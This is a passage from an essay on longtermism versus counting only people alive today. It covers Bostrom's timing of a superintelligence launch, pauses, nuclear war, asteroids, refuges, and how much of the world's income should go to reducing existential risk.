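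Bostrom's argument faces a harder problem because he writes in a note that the risk of catastrophe could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years each. The average is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than the 40 people could expect without a launch. Each person's prospects are the same as in a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone, so anyone who accepts that gamble on these grounds should accept the massacre too. Most people would be appalled by the massacre. They could reject both, but would then need a moral principle beyond adding up each person's expected years.

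Bostrom doesn't claim that this sum is the whole of ethics. In reply to a reader, he suggested that concern for existing people might be one part of a more complex view, or one group in a moral parliament. He said the companion analysis, which would include possible future people, might never be done. He also admits that people care about their families, but he thinks the effects may roughly cancel, since concern for children and grandchildren favours waiting and concern for parents and grandparents favours speed.

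Living people's interests also differ. Those who are old, ill or miserable have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. Jones finds a similar division between rich people and poor people, for whom extra income matters a great deal. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore make the best launch date earlier.

Medical progress without superintelligence would push back the best date to launch it. Bostrom calculates that if doctors could soon reduce deaths from ageing by 90%, a fifty-year wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. Research on ageing is therefore a way to make waiting safer for people alive today. His main tables leave out this possibility, and he does not estimate how likely it is.

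He also warns that attempts to pause could go wrong. Developers might move to less careful countries or work in secret. Computers would keep improving during the pause, so progress might be explosive afterward. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He thinks it is less risky for a leading company to use its lead for extra precautions, because that pause ends when its rivals catch up. He does not base policy recommendations on the models alone.

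### Wars, asteroids and refuges

The two views also differ on which disasters to prevent. Someone who counts only living people should regard a war that kills 99% of them as almost as bad as extinction, contrary to Parfit's ranking. Many people seem to start from a similar position. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23% judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when people were prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

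Nuclear war is the clearest practical case where counting only people alive today changes priorities. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%, against 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI. If a full-scale war would kill five billion people and an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion, the expected deaths are 250 million from war and 800 million from AI. War is then about a third as serious as AI for living people, but only a hundredth as serious as an existential risk. Shulman and Thornley conclude that strong longtermists with a fixed budget would probably move some money from preventing nuclear war to AI and pandemics. They add that a war could leave the survivors more vulnerable to other existential dangers, which narrows the gap.

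Asteroids are a rarer danger, and the case for spending more on them depends heavily on future people. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending a further $1.2 billion on detection would save fewer than three living people in expectation, even if any impact by an undiscovered asteroid more than 10 kilometres across would kill everyone. That is about $450 million per life, or 45 times what American agencies would pay. The programme would be more cost-effective than bednets only if future people count and there are astronomical numbers of them. Matheny's older figures are more favourable: his $20 billion deflection system would save 4,000 living people at $5 million each, which American agencies would think worthwhile if they valued foreign lives as highly as American ones.

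The two views differ most on refuges, which are large, well-stocked shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley call them "pure longtermist goods", meaning things that do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects.

Suppose refuges would keep 10,000 people alive in a global catastrophe, which has a 1.85% chance of happening in the next decade. They would save at most 185 people in expectation, worth about $1.9 billion at $10 million a life. Suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance of a plague that would kill everyone outside the refuges, and the people inside would rebuild. With 10^14 future lives at stake, the refuges would save ten billion lives in expectation. They would be less useful against a hostile AI, which could look for the people inside.

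Shulman and Thornley want governments to count what citizens would willingly pay for a moral cause, even when they gain nothing themselves. The US Department of Justice did something similar when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If each American would pay $5 a year to protect the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Over ten years, that is almost nine times what the lives of the 185 people would justify. Longtermists could raise the budget by persuading more people to care.

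### How much spending is enough?

Greaves and Tarsney argue that the usual case for longtermism supports only a minimal form of it. On this view, philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should put significantly more resources into reducing existential risks from technology. This might mean less than 2% of the world's income. Expansive longtermism goes further in three ways:

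- Many different kinds of action, not just reducing these risks, can greatly improve the far future.
- Effects on the far future decide which option is best in nearly every choice that people face.
- All this would stay true for decades even if people devoted more than half of the world's income to the far future.

The second claim applies even to choosing breakfast. An expensive breakfast leaves less money to save, which slightly slows economic growth, and growth may affect humanity's long-term prospects. If 10^30 lives are at stake, even this tiny effect might matter more than how the food tastes. Greaves and Tarsney find this reasoning suggestive but inconclusive. Someone who counts only living people can ignore it, because a tiny change in the chance of a catastrophe is worth very little when only eight billion lives depend on it.

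The third claim depends on how much better it is to reduce existential risk than to help people now. Greaves and Tarsney suppose that the world spends $1 billion a year on reducing these risks, or 0.001% of its income, and that doubling the spending halves what an extra dollar achieves. If an extra dollar spent on reducing risk now does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year, the ideal level of spending is about 0.25% of the world's income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the ideal is 71%, which leaves about $3,600 a year for each person.

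Some longtermists reportedly put the ratio at ten or less, and others at 10,000 or more. At Greaves and MacAskill's ratio of 4,000 between AI safety and bednets, with 10^14 future lives, the ideal would be half of the world's income.

In an unpleasant version of such a world, most people would work on asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism, while a few grew just enough rice and beans to feed them all. Greaves and Tarsney think it more plausible that, after a modest amount of direct spending, the best ways to reduce risk would be good government, education and prosperity. They also doubt that people would tolerate the unpleasant version for long. Even if it were the best outcome, they say, people wouldn't necessarily have a duty to bring it about.

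Ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets a much lower limit on spending. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost at most $400 billion over ten years, or about 0.14% of American output each year. They argue that spending far more would reduce existential risk only slightly further, because the most promising projects would already have funding. Each measure also leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ escapes and, if it does, a 10% chance that it destroys humanity's future, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point.

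A government that followed strong longtermism would go further. It might build sealed underground colonies, pay scientists to abandon dangerous research, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject this. Their claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis achieves almost as much is plausible for vaccines and laboratory safety, where cheap measures still lack funding. It is less convincing for AI, because the most effective measure might be a long delay, and the main drawback of a delay is what living people lose by waiting. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures and longer lives. A government that counted only people alive today could fund the same safety research as a longtermist government and still launch superintelligence decades earlier.
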